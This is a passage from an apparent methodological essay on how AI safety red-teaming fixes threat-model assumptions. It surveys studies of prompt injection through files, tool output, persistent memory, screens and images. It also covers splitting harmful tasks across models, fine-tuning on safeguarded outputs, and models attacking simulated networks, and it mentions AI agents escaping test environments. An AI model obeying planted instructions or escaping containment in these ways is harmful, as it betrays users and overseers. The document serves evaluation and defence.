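Safeguards designed for chat may not help much here. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 40 programming and administration tasks on an isolated computer and planted instructions in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. On a subset where attacks often worked, classifiers made for chat safety reduced the success rate from 58.2% with no defence to about 44%. Stricter instructions in the prompt reduced it to 14.3%, although Nasr and colleagues broke defences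 of that kind with adaptive attacks.

No model in this test explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. An evaluator who checked for refusal phrases would have counted nearly every run as a successful attack, even though the agent did not act on the planted text in about four out of five runs.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Many agents save notes and put them back into the prompt in later sessions, so a planted instruction can take effect long after the agent read it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models handled a later task in 1,227 cases, running each case with and without a planted memory. The models responded correctly 91% to 97% of the time with clean memory, but gave the response the attacker wanted 55% to 67% of the time with planted memory.

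Pairing the runs shows that the planted memory caused the change. But human reviewers selected the cases partly for whether the memory system could store the planted text, so the figures probably leave out some attacks that would have failed at that step.

Gao and colleagues also tested defences that check each note before saving it. These defences worked much better against a single harmful note than against several notes that are harmful only in combination or against a note that matters only in a particular situation.

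Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems over 155 series of tasks. They planted text once, in the output of a single tool, and counted only its effects in later sessions. Their measures include the share of later sessions in which the attack works and the share of series in which it works at least once. The second is a best-of-K rate in which the victim's later sessions count as the attempts. None of the systems was immune, and tuning the planted text to the memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

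### Images and sound

Some agents operate a computer by looking at pictures of the screen. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an average of 3.13% of attacks on these agents succeeded, compared with 2.51% for coding agents and 4.82% for agents using other tools. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable through the screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, than through other tools, where 8.9% did. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable through the screen, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%. An evaluator who tested either model only with the text-based tools would have reported little more than half the rate on screens.

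Only eight scenarios used screens, so these differences may partly reflect what the scenarios required. The published confidence interval for the screen attacks, 2.96% to 3.31%, covers chance variation between attempts but not the choice of scenarios.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a chat model with a similar weakness. The model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. They report no success rates for this case.

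Evaluators sometimes test voice assistants by having a computer read out text attacks. Wang and colleagues object that this leaves out accents, tone, background noise and interruptions, all of which a real caller can vary. Their argument doesn't establish how much these factors change the success rate.

### Several models, or one that the attacker has changed

An attacker can also spread a harmful task over several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in 2024 that people could misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) turns this idea into a threat model. The attacker has a weak model on their own computer and access to a strong one with safeguards. They send the strong model parts of the task that look harmless, then have the weak model combine the answers. An evaluator who scored each request to the strong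 model separately would find nothing wrong.

To measure the danger, an evaluator needs to know what the strong model contributes:

uplift = success rate with both models − success rate with the weak model alone.

If the weak model can already do the task, a high success rate with both models is weak evidence about the strong one. The benchmark therefore requires tasks on which the weak model does barely better than random guessing. According to the benchmark paper, providers can detect this kind of misuse only by looking for patterns across separate conversations, since no single prompt reveals it.

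*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) studies an attacker who needs the strong model only to prepare the attack. The attacker trains an openly released model on the strong model's answers to harmless questions, which also makes the open model better at harmful tasks. The strong model never gives a harmful answer, so its own attack success rate could be zero.

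Wang and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's published weights can usually break its safeguards with a little further training. A test that only sends prompts to an open model therefore covers only attackers who have the weights but choose not to change them. GCG and similar searches also leave the weights unchanged, so their results on open models are more useful as evidence about closed models that might share the weakness.

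### The case for testing products first

Wang and colleagues want red teamers to prioritise realistic threats against particular products. One reason is that harm depends on how a model is used. A writing assistant for novelists may need to produce scenes that a children's maths tutor should refuse. Another is that a model can seem safe alone but become dangerous once it can run code or make payments. The system around the model can also leak information, as when encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a chat.

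Deployment gives defenders more options too. A provider can monitor a whole conversation, ban an account or fix a weakness soon after someone finds it. An attack that needs thousands of undisguised queries may succeed against a model in a laboratory but get the attacker banned in deployment. So a model-only test can overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

They also warn against relying on scores. If a red team makes one brilliant attempt that succeeds and then stops, it reports that the model failed 100% of the time. If it also makes 99 unsuccessful attempts, it reports 1% for the same model. The same caution applies to Dziemian and colleagues' rates, which count every attempt by both beginners and experts.

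Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scheme the team uses to record threats. The table shows the scheme applied to their example of an assistant that summarises email, and to the imagined evaluator's chatbot test.

| Component | Email assistant | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant and the user's inbox | The model alone |
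| Actor | A scammer who emails the user | The user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Instructions hidden in an email | A known suffix added to a request |
| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | Safety training does not cover every input |
| Impact | A malicious link that may steal data or install malware | A harmful answer |

The actor need not be hostile, since ordinary users can also trigger failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working back to the ways someone could cause it, which makes testers less likely to overlook routes outside the chat box. In one operation, Microsoft's testers learned what internal functions a product had, used planted text to make it write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would not have revealed any of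 this.

Another of their eight lessons is that simple methods often work as well as, or better than, gradient searches like GCG. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, because a benchmark can measure only harms already defined. The lessons come from experience and case studies, without success rates or controlled comparisons. They are good evidence that such attacks exist in real products, but they can't show how common each kind is.

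### What model tests are still good for

The main argument for testing models separately is that a product test can hide the cause of a result. Suppose a model complies with 20% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks get through. If the filter misses only attacks that also fool the model, 10% get through. A test of the whole product measures only this combined rate, but if a company later uses the same model without the filter, 20% of attacks will succeed. Wang and colleagues accept this point and advise red teams to test each safeguard separately as well as in place.

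Model tests can also reveal weaknesses in future products. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The models seem to share a weakness in how they follow instructions, so a developer who finds it in one product should expect it in the next.

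Testing a model alone has limits. The most effective attack strategies mostly differed between coding, screen use and other tool use. In MemoryDojo, the choice of memory system affected whether a planted instruction could still do harm in later sessions, which no test of the model alone could reveal. Developers who sell one model to thousands of companies have good reason to test it on its own, but the companies still need to test what they build with it.

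### Conventions in system tests

Testers of whole products also fix some conditions by habit. According to *AutoPI* (2026), prompt injection benchmarks usually pair a fixed user task with a fixed attacker goal, and most published success rates still come from a fixed set of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' main results come from one simple agent program that runs a single command at a time, so they claim their absolute rates only for that program.

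Dziemian and colleagues state clearly that their attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, but could plant text in only one place and could not follow up after the agent responded. The first two conditions made the attack easier than most real ones. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because an attacker who could plant text in several places, or had no need to hide, might do better.

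The rule for success can also vary within one study. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, human attackers had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's. The humans' lead over the automated attacks may therefore have been larger than measured.

Repeating a test with new attacks and scenarios makes such conditions harder to miss. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of Dziemian and colleagues' competition up to August 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the strongest attacks still succeed against even the most robust models.

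### A cyber range and its conditions

A December 2026 report shows how much the stated conditions of a system test can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether AI models can attack computer networks, so here the model is the attacker. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring that real defenders use. It then built simulated networks called cyber ranges.

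AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its earlier range, a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

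Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, but only for this network under these conditions.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can combine that figure with AISI's to get a success rate for the public version, because an attack takes many steps and an attacker can reword a refused request. AISI's test is the right one for assessing an attacker who has the model without its safeguards.

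The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, which probably matters a great deal over 15 hours. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes a test in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency compromised their first three machines, but the target's security team cut these off within 20 minutes. When the test resumed on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, the testers still found routes through accounts and cloud settings. So an active security team could have stopped some of the models' runs, but would not necessarily have closed every route, even by responding quickly.

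The third condition was a mistake. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold. The result is good evidence that they can get from a foothold to full control, but weak evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

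Zorz lists other conditions that probably helped the models, such as a Windows protection that AISI turned off because it did not work well in the simulation. The lack of cloud services and real users could have hindered or helped the models, since a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to search.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this network, because they might do better with more money, better tools or human help. It doesn't apply to attacks on real companies, where a security team might stop a model that succeeded here. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the missing defenders and faulty router cannot easily explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Sol might, however, have done better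 with more time.

AISI also kept the range off the internet, which matters for the safety of the test. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other systems, so a test's threat model can leave out the test environment itself.

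## Why these conventions persist and when they are justified

In each of the seven cases, evaluators held something fixed that attackers could change. The table shows what happened when researchers changed it.

| Case | Held fixed | Where the habit came from | Change tested | How far the result moved | Attempts equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Attacker sees numbers, not timings | Purely mathematical definitions, and a belief that timing leaks little | Timing the computation | From guessing among 2^256 secrets to telling a right guess from a wrong one 88% of the time | In effect, since more guessing would not have helped |
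| Image classifiers | Small pixel changes | A toy problem that was easy to score | One random rotation and shift | Accuracy from 93% to 61% | Yes |
| Suffix attacks | Adversarial text at the end | The first successful suffix attack | Text in front, or spread through the request | Average ASR from 56% to 52% in front, and from 67% to 80% when spread out | Yes |
| One wording | One English version of each request | Benchmarks that list each request once | Four more wordings | From 7.6% to 16.8% of requests broken on GPT-4o-mini | In effect, since repeating one wording broke no more |
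| One message | A new conversation each time | Automated attacks that send one message | Experts in a chat window | 20 to 65 points higher | No |
| Known attacks | Published attack texts | Benchmarks with built-in attacks | Search against the finished defence | From 1% to 99% for one defence | No |
| Model alone | Attack through the chat box | Chatbots without tools | Text hidden in an agent's data | From 5.7% to 27.1% of sessions | Yes, but the scenarios differed |

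Among the five language-model cases, the two comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts show the largest gaps. Turns and adaptation may still matter. In Anthropic's tests, a better-trained attacker did much better without extra attempts. Nobody has yet made the equivalent comparison for conversations.

### Three kinds of omission

Some of these habits fix a value that nobody thinks to vary, such as the position of a suffix, the wording of a request or the kind of change to an image. The value is usually in the test script, where it is easy to find, and trying another often takes little more than an edit and a new run. It is harder to know how many values to try. Zhou and colleagues found that one of their five wordings exposed, on average, about 53% of the requests that all five exposed together, and that about three exposed 85%. These figures describe only those five wordings, three of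 which relied on the same Chinese translation software, and a sixth of a different kind might expose many more requests.

Other conventions cap the number of attempts, the number of turns or the effort that goes into adapting an attack. Evaluators can hardly overlook a cap, since every test has to stop somewhere, but they can easily forget to report it. Each increase makes testing more expensive, and there is no natural place to stop. A provider can sometimes impose a similar cap on real attackers by limiting requests or closing accounts, but it cannot make users phrase their requests in only one way.

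The hardest omissions to find are channels outside the boundary of the test, such as timing, connected tools or a model's published weights. They may not appear in the script, so an evaluator could vary every setting in it without finding them. The gap in the WPA2 proofs, for example, went unnoticed for over a decade. Once found, such a channel may be easy or impossible to close. A small patch fixed WPA2, but a developer cannot take back a model's published weights.

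Some dimensions belong to more than one group. For example, a conversation adds messages, which are a resource, and a history, which a one-message test never varies.

### Inherited rules and comparable scores

The rules for attacking image classifiers began as a convenience. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the first observations about small pixel changes had no security purpose. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy then proposed an easy-to-score toy problem, in which a classifier should make no errors within a fixed distance of each picture. They hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems, but the best solutions trained classifiers directly on the score and did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow also co-wrote the Gilmer paper, so its account of what the three intended is first-hand.

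Language-model researchers inherited smaller details along with the suffix. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that most competitive automated attacks try to make the model begin its reply with a phrase supplied by the dataset, and that nearly all these phrases follow one template. A model that would naturally agree using different words is harder to attack this way, so it looks more robust than it is. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrases but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends on them much less.

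Researchers often reuse existing datasets on purpose. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports on semi-structured interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets, some because they had found little else available and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too, and rarely questioned it.

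Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single-turn tests and only three on multi-turn ones. Interviewees said that conversations can expose failures that single messages miss, so ignorance does not explain this imbalance well. The count of three may be slightly low, since a fourth person mentioned their team's paper on conversational red teaming.

The sample is narrow. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, starting with those whose datasets and papers were most popular. The 22 who accepted included 15 doctoral students and only three people from industry. One interviewee described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so some of the answers probably describe practice well before 2026.

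*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 published benchmarks and found similar habits. Of these benchmarks, 79% reduce safety mainly or entirely to pass or fail, 81% test only for risks defined in advance, 89% use fixed data and 68% rely on single-turn exchanges. The review's definition of safety includes bias and toxicity as well as deliberate attacks, so these percentages are not specific to jailbreak tests, and a single-turn test of bias may miss less than a single-turn test of jailbreaks.

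Pass-or-fail scores are easy to compare, but a model that reveals a useless fragment can get the same score as one that gives full instructions. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues found that 94% acknowledge some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but only 34% document what they leave out. Readers can't learn from a general disclaimer whether a benchmark tested attacks that take more than one message.

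### Cost, tools and judges

Varying several dimensions together quickly multiplies the number of replies an evaluator needs. Trying every combination of three positions and five wordings 25 times for each of 100 requests takes 37,500 replies, even in single-turn tests. Automated searches require far more computation. With GCG's default settings, running a new search for each of the 100 requests at each of the three positions would take nearly 77 million runs of the model.

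Human testers are expensive too. If one red teamer spent the full half hour on each of the 240 requests in the 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues, testing a single defence would take 120 hours. The researchers write that the cost makes large-scale human testing rare outside industry. A person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described another obstacle, saying that OpenAI had banned their laboratory from its API because of its red-teaming work.

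Unreleased code can leave a gap in an otherwise careful study. Li, Han and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack close to their threat model, because nobody had released its code. Including it would have helped show how much of the experts' advantage came from conversation and how much from human skill.

Shared toolboxes are meant to solve this problem, but Beyer and colleagues find that many researchers avoid them because they are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated. Academics get little career reward for maintaining them. Researchers who use a toolbox inherit its developers' choices, while those who write their own code get results that are hard to compare with others'.

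A new form of attack may also need a new judge. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that the attack success rates they produced differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models. Developers also train most judges on English text and test them mainly on English. Evaluators who add a language or a style of attack therefore have to check the judge again, or they may mistake its errors for a weakness in the model.

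Zhou and colleagues did this check for their reworded requests using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa between their judge and a person on whether replies were unsafe was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in a mixture of the two.

Cost and software explain fixed values and capped resources better than they explain missing channels. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) point to a disconnect between AI red teaming and the much older field of cybersecurity. They also criticise companies for testing finished products instead of questioning the design much earlier. They offer no measurements, but the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues fit part of their account. All 22 interviewees had a computer science background, and none had worked with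 experts from other fields on red teaming. However, the interview study excluded work centred on security exploits, code generation or several media, so its sample cannot show how many people test those channels.

### The case for fixed rules

Without shared rules, small differences in set-up can be mistaken for discoveries. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six reasonable ways, varying the chat template, the model's numerical precision and the tokens the search could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and fell to 47% without one. The 14-point range with a system prompt is almost as large as the 15-point advantage of prefixes over suffixes that Eddoubi and colleagues measured on Qwen. If one laboratory tested prefixes and another tested suffixes, each with its own settings, nobody could tell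 whether the position or the settings had changed the result.

The number of attempts also has to match. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the usual mistake to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, a comparison that would be unfair no matter how many patients were enrolled.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small, flawed benchmarks. Fifty requests can be enough to reveal a large effect, and smaller experiments let researchers test more ideas. Image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard scores were biased and often didn't match human judgement. In tests of general knowledge, a model's score on 100 well-chosen questions can predict its score on more than 15,000.

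This last example is less reassuring for security, because a sample of questions can estimate an average but may miss the exceptions an attacker looks for. A small benchmark may therefore be large enough to show that a new attack works but too small to show that a defence works.

Fixed rules can also keep evaluators from spending time on attacks that nobody would use. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the suggestion that drivers might alter their licence plates so that a traffic camera's software misreads them. A misreading would only send the photograph to a person for review. A driver who wants to avoid a fine would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.

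Evaluators can make the opposite mistake and count attacks that no user could carry out. Researchers generally agree that automated searches should not use a chat template's special tokens, and this rule is sound because a chat user cannot normally enter them. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations often fail to filter these tokens out, though tightening the filter lowered the attack success rate in their test only from 78% to 77%.

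### A test for a justified convention

A convention is justified in a safety claim if the evaluator declares it, if it matches a real limit on attackers, and if the conclusion covers only attacks within that limit.

Evaluators are most likely to fail the condition about real limits, because cost, missing software and unreliable judges limit them but not attackers. Nasr and colleagues set the limit at computation that current technology cannot deliver, so they do not consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if it fails after a group of graphics processors runs for 24 hours. Evaluators who cannot pay for that much computation learn little about attackers with larger budgets.

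Some real limits on attackers depend on the product. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture. A test that allowed only a few attempts would then be realistic, if the person could not open another account. Li, Han and colleagues did not let their red teamers write the beginning of the model's reply, because users of an ordinary chat window cannot do that. The same rule would be wrong for a model sold through a programming interface that lets users do so.

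A convention's assumption about attackers needs to be realistic only when it restricts them. An evaluator who assumes attackers have more knowledge or computing power than they are likely to have may overstate the danger, but will not make the system look safer than it is.

Researchers can also hold a variable constant to isolate a cause, even when attackers can vary it. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero for this reason, and they limit their claim accordingly by calling their result a lower bound on the risk in deployment.

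The small-change rule for image classifiers is justified in a certificate that covers only the stated bound, because that guarantee does not depend on how real attackers behave. A company's claim that its stop-sign detector is secure does depend on how they behave, so the rule does not justify that claim.

The imagined evaluator's suffix test doesn't show that her chatbot is safe, even if she discloses every choice, because any user can move the suffix or send it twice. She can still report her 8% as the result for one known suffix, placed at the end and sent once, but a customer who wants to know how well the chatbot resists a determined attacker needs a different test.

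## Checking a threat model one assumption at a time

The imagined evaluator can find out how much her 8% depends on her conventions by changing them and measuring again. She lists every choice she fixed and what a real attacker could choose instead. Then she changes one choice at a time, tries some combinations, and reports the spread of the results. She has to keep the number of attempts equal throughout, or she won't know whether a rise came from the changed choice or from extra attempts.

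### Listing the choices

She goes through the three parts of M = (s, D, C), which are the success criterion s, the population of requests D and the attack conditions C, and writes down everything she fixed. Some of these choices were defaults in her software, such as the chat template, the temperature and the maximum reply length. Zhou and colleagues, for example, cut replies off at 256 tokens. A real attacker would have no reason to do that, and a harmful answer with a long preamble might look safe at that length.

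Yu and colleagues recommend recording the interface and date of access, the sampling parameters, the random seeds, and the exact text of the system prompt and the judge's instructions. They checked one well-documented benchmark, AIR 2024, against their recommendations. AIR 2024 names GPT-4o as its judge but does not fully record the settings or specify whether the researchers used the chat page or the API.

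For each choice she then lists values that an attacker could pick. Here are six of them, with two alternatives each.

| Choice | Her test | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the suffix | End of the request | Start; scattered through the request |
| Wording | Original English | Paraphrase; Chinese translation |
| Suffix | One published string | Another published string; one tuned to this chatbot |
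| Route | Typed into the chat | Uploaded document; image |
| Conversation | First message | After a harmless exchange; split over three messages |
| Temperature | The service's default | Zero; the highest the interface allows |

### Published lists of attacks

Evaluators can also check published catalogues for choices their threat model leaves out. Three well-known ones are MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems; NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning; and the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, a list of major risks. They are most useful for finding channels outside the chat box. For example, an entry for prompt injection is a reminder to test uploaded documents. They are less useful for finding values the threat model holds fixed, such as where the attacker puts the text or how many times they try, because a single "prompt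 injection" entry covers every variation.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injection into nine binary properties, including whether the system trusts the source of the text, whether the user can see it, whether the attack takes effect only under some condition, and whether it changes the agent's memory. The paper includes a property only if changing it affects which defences work or what a defence has to observe. An evaluator can use the same rule to decide which choices to give a row in her own table.

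They also tested whether the list helps find weaknesses. They took 40 office-assistant cases in which planted instructions had never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, and had a language model rewrite each case to have three chosen properties. The new instructions took effect only under a condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and tried to change what the agent wrote rather than which tools it used. They succeeded in seven of the 40 cases (17.5%).

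Each original case had one rewritten version, so the attacker did not gain extra variants to try. But the rewriting changed three properties at once, as well as the attacker's goal. Getting an agent to report a wrong figure may be easier than getting it to send an unwanted email. The experiment shows that the original cases missed something, but not which property was responsible.

The nine properties do not include the position of the text, the number of attempts or whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Chang and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and they suggest adding a property for whether the attack arrives as text, image or audio.

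Yu and colleagues offer a broader scheme. They sort benchmarks by whether evaluators are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| Category | What the benchmark does | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Tests for a verified risk with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Searches for new forms of a risk that evaluators anticipate | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Tests for a problem that other researchers have documented but safety evaluators usually ignore | 5 |
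| Unknown unknowns | Looks for behaviour nobody predicted | 2 |

The "unknown knowns" are the most useful category for someone writing a list, who can find them by reading. For example, cryptographers knew about timing leaks decades before anyone measured them in chatbots. The scheme is otherwise too coarse for this job, because a benchmark of fixed single messages and one of fixed conversations can both count as "known knowns" even though they make different assumptions about the attacker.

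### One change and the same number of attempts

Suppose the evaluator starts with position and allows 30 attempts per request. In the control, she puts the suffix at the end all 30 times. In the test, she uses each of the three positions ten times. She keeps everything else the same, including the temperature, which should be the one real users get.

Suppose the control breaks 19 of her 100 requests and the test breaks 27. Fifteen requests break both times, 12 break only in the test and four break only in the control. The evidence about position comes from the 16 requests whose results differed. If position made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. She has a reason to test more requests, but she can't yet conclude that position matters.

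Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty with 370 requests. When they compared one new wording with the original, the outcome changed for a median of only 26 requests. They calculate that their tests had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if about 78% of those changes went in the same direction. So "no significant difference" from a test of 100 requests is weak evidence that a choice doesn't matter.

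She should not run a significance test comparing the combined figure for all three positions with the figure for one attempt at the end, because the combined figure includes that attempt and can never be lower. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording as a control, none of the 370 requests became newly unsafe. This puts the true share of requests that would become unsafe on repetition below about 1% with 95% confidence, at least at temperature zero.

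Rewording a request can also change what it asks for, and an evaluator who doesn't check for this could mistake an easier request for a weakness in the model. Zhou and colleagues had their judge check whether each rewording kept the original intent. Excluding rewordings that didn't lowered the share of requests for which at least one wording succeeded only from 27.8% to 25.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so altered requests explain little of the increase on that model.

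She also has to define an attempt before she starts. A request split over three messages could count as one attempt or three. If each message uses one of the attacker's queries, counting messages is fairer. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for evaluators to fix attempt budgets in advance. Otherwise an evaluator can keep adding attempts until a difference appears and then stop.

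One control can serve all six choices. With 30 attempts at each of 100 requests, the control and six tests need 21,000 replies.

### Combinations

Some weaknesses appear only when two choices change together. Maple and colleagues found one when they tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model a code and then sends the request in that code. Against Mistral-7B, the three codes that left ten or fewer letters unchanged succeeded on 17% to 28% of requests with one example of the code, and on none with two or more. An evaluator who had fixed the number of examples at two could have tried all three codes and seen no successful attacks.

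Maple and colleagues varied only two settings, so they could test all 36 combinations. The imagined evaluator has six settings with three values each, which gives 3^6 = 729 combinations. Testing each combination once on every request would take 72,900 replies.

Software testers have the same problem and often use a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings. Stronger arrays cover combinations of three or more settings. The array below covers four of her choices in nine tests instead of 81.

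| Test | Position | Wording | Route | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End | Original | Typed | First message |
| 2 | End | Paraphrase | Document | Split |
| 3 | End | Chinese | Image | After an exchange |
| 4 | Start | Original | Document | After an exchange |
| 5 | Start | Paraphrase | Image | First message |
| 6 | Start | Chinese | Typed | Split |
| 7 | Scattered | Original | Image | Split |
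| 8 | Scattered | Paraphrase | Typed | After an exchange |
| 9 | Scattered | Chinese | Document | First message |

Any two columns contain all nine possible pairs of values. With six choices, there are 135 pairs to cover, and each test covers 15 of them. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 12 as the smallest number of tests that covers them all, and 12 tests are also enough for seven choices. Running 12 tests on each of 100 requests produces 1,200 replies.

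The method works in ordinary software because most bugs depend on only a few settings. NIST's guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that 67% of the failures in one NASA database system depended on the value of a single setting. Testing all pairs of values would have caught 93%, and testing all triples 98%. In the systems NIST studied, no failure depended on more than six settings. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing of four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

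Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. The evaluator's six choices have 540 possible triples of values, and 12 tests can include at most 240 of them. If her chatbot fails only when a Chinese request arrives in an image after a harmless exchange, she has less than an even chance of testing that triple. Covering every triple would take at least 27 tests. The saving is greater when each setting has only two values. For ten on-off options, which have 1,024 combinations, Kuhn and colleagues show 13 tests that cover every triple.

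The method will also probably work less well on chatbots than on databases. A software bug usually appears every time the tester enters the right values, but a model may refuse the first time and comply on the tenth, so the tester has to try each setting several times. Nobody has shown that jailbreaks depend on as few settings as software bugs do. Even if most do, an attacker can deliberately look for the exceptions. An array also covers only the values on the list, so it doesn't test a fourth position or a seventh language that the evaluator left out.

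If one of the 12 tests succeeds on many requests, she still has to find out why, because each test changes several choices at once. She can start from that test's settings and restore one original choice at a time, using the same number of attempts each time, until the success rate falls.

Evaluators can apply the same idea to tests that already exist. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests covers, even if nobody designed it as a covering array. Chang and colleagues made a similar calculation for nine prompt injection benchmarks. Their nine properties have 144 possible pairs of values, and 19 of those pairs, or 13%, appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 pairs that combine two of the less common values, 15 were missing. One benchmark contains more than 208,000 attacks, but they all belong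 to four scenarios.

### The judge's settings

The evaluator should also vary her judge, even though no attacker controls it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's instructions that all use the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to score the same set of replies, which six models had given to 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the version, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only about two percentage points.

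Some versions asked the judge to assess each claim separately, and some gave it the role of an expert. These differences mattered less than the choice of words. Among versions with the same structure and role, DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20 points.

Most of this instability came from requests about copyright, which make up a quarter of the list. Across the 12 versions, the harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang's headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably judges recognise instructions for weapons or cybercrime, but it does show that an overall score can depend heavily on one disputed category. Rewording also reordered some models in the middle of the ranking, though DeepSeek nearly always ranked as the least safe.

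This check takes little work because the evaluator can rescore stored replies. But she should not combine the judges' verdicts as she combines attacks. An attacker who tries three positions has three chances to succeed, but a reply does not become harmful because one of 12 judges misclassified it. She should report the range across judges and have people read the replies on which the judges disagree. Zhang did not collect human labels, so the study can't show which version was most accurate.

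### Stronger attackers and unseen attacks

An evaluator who has results for several attackers can check them against each other. An attacker who can do everything a weaker attacker can, and more, should succeed at least as often. Researchers call it hardness inversion when the measured success rate falls as the attacker gets stronger. Unless the drop is due to chance, the stronger attacker's search missed attacks that were available to it.

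For example, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search fooled a classifier less often than one random rotation did. Only comparing the two shows that something is wrong with the search.

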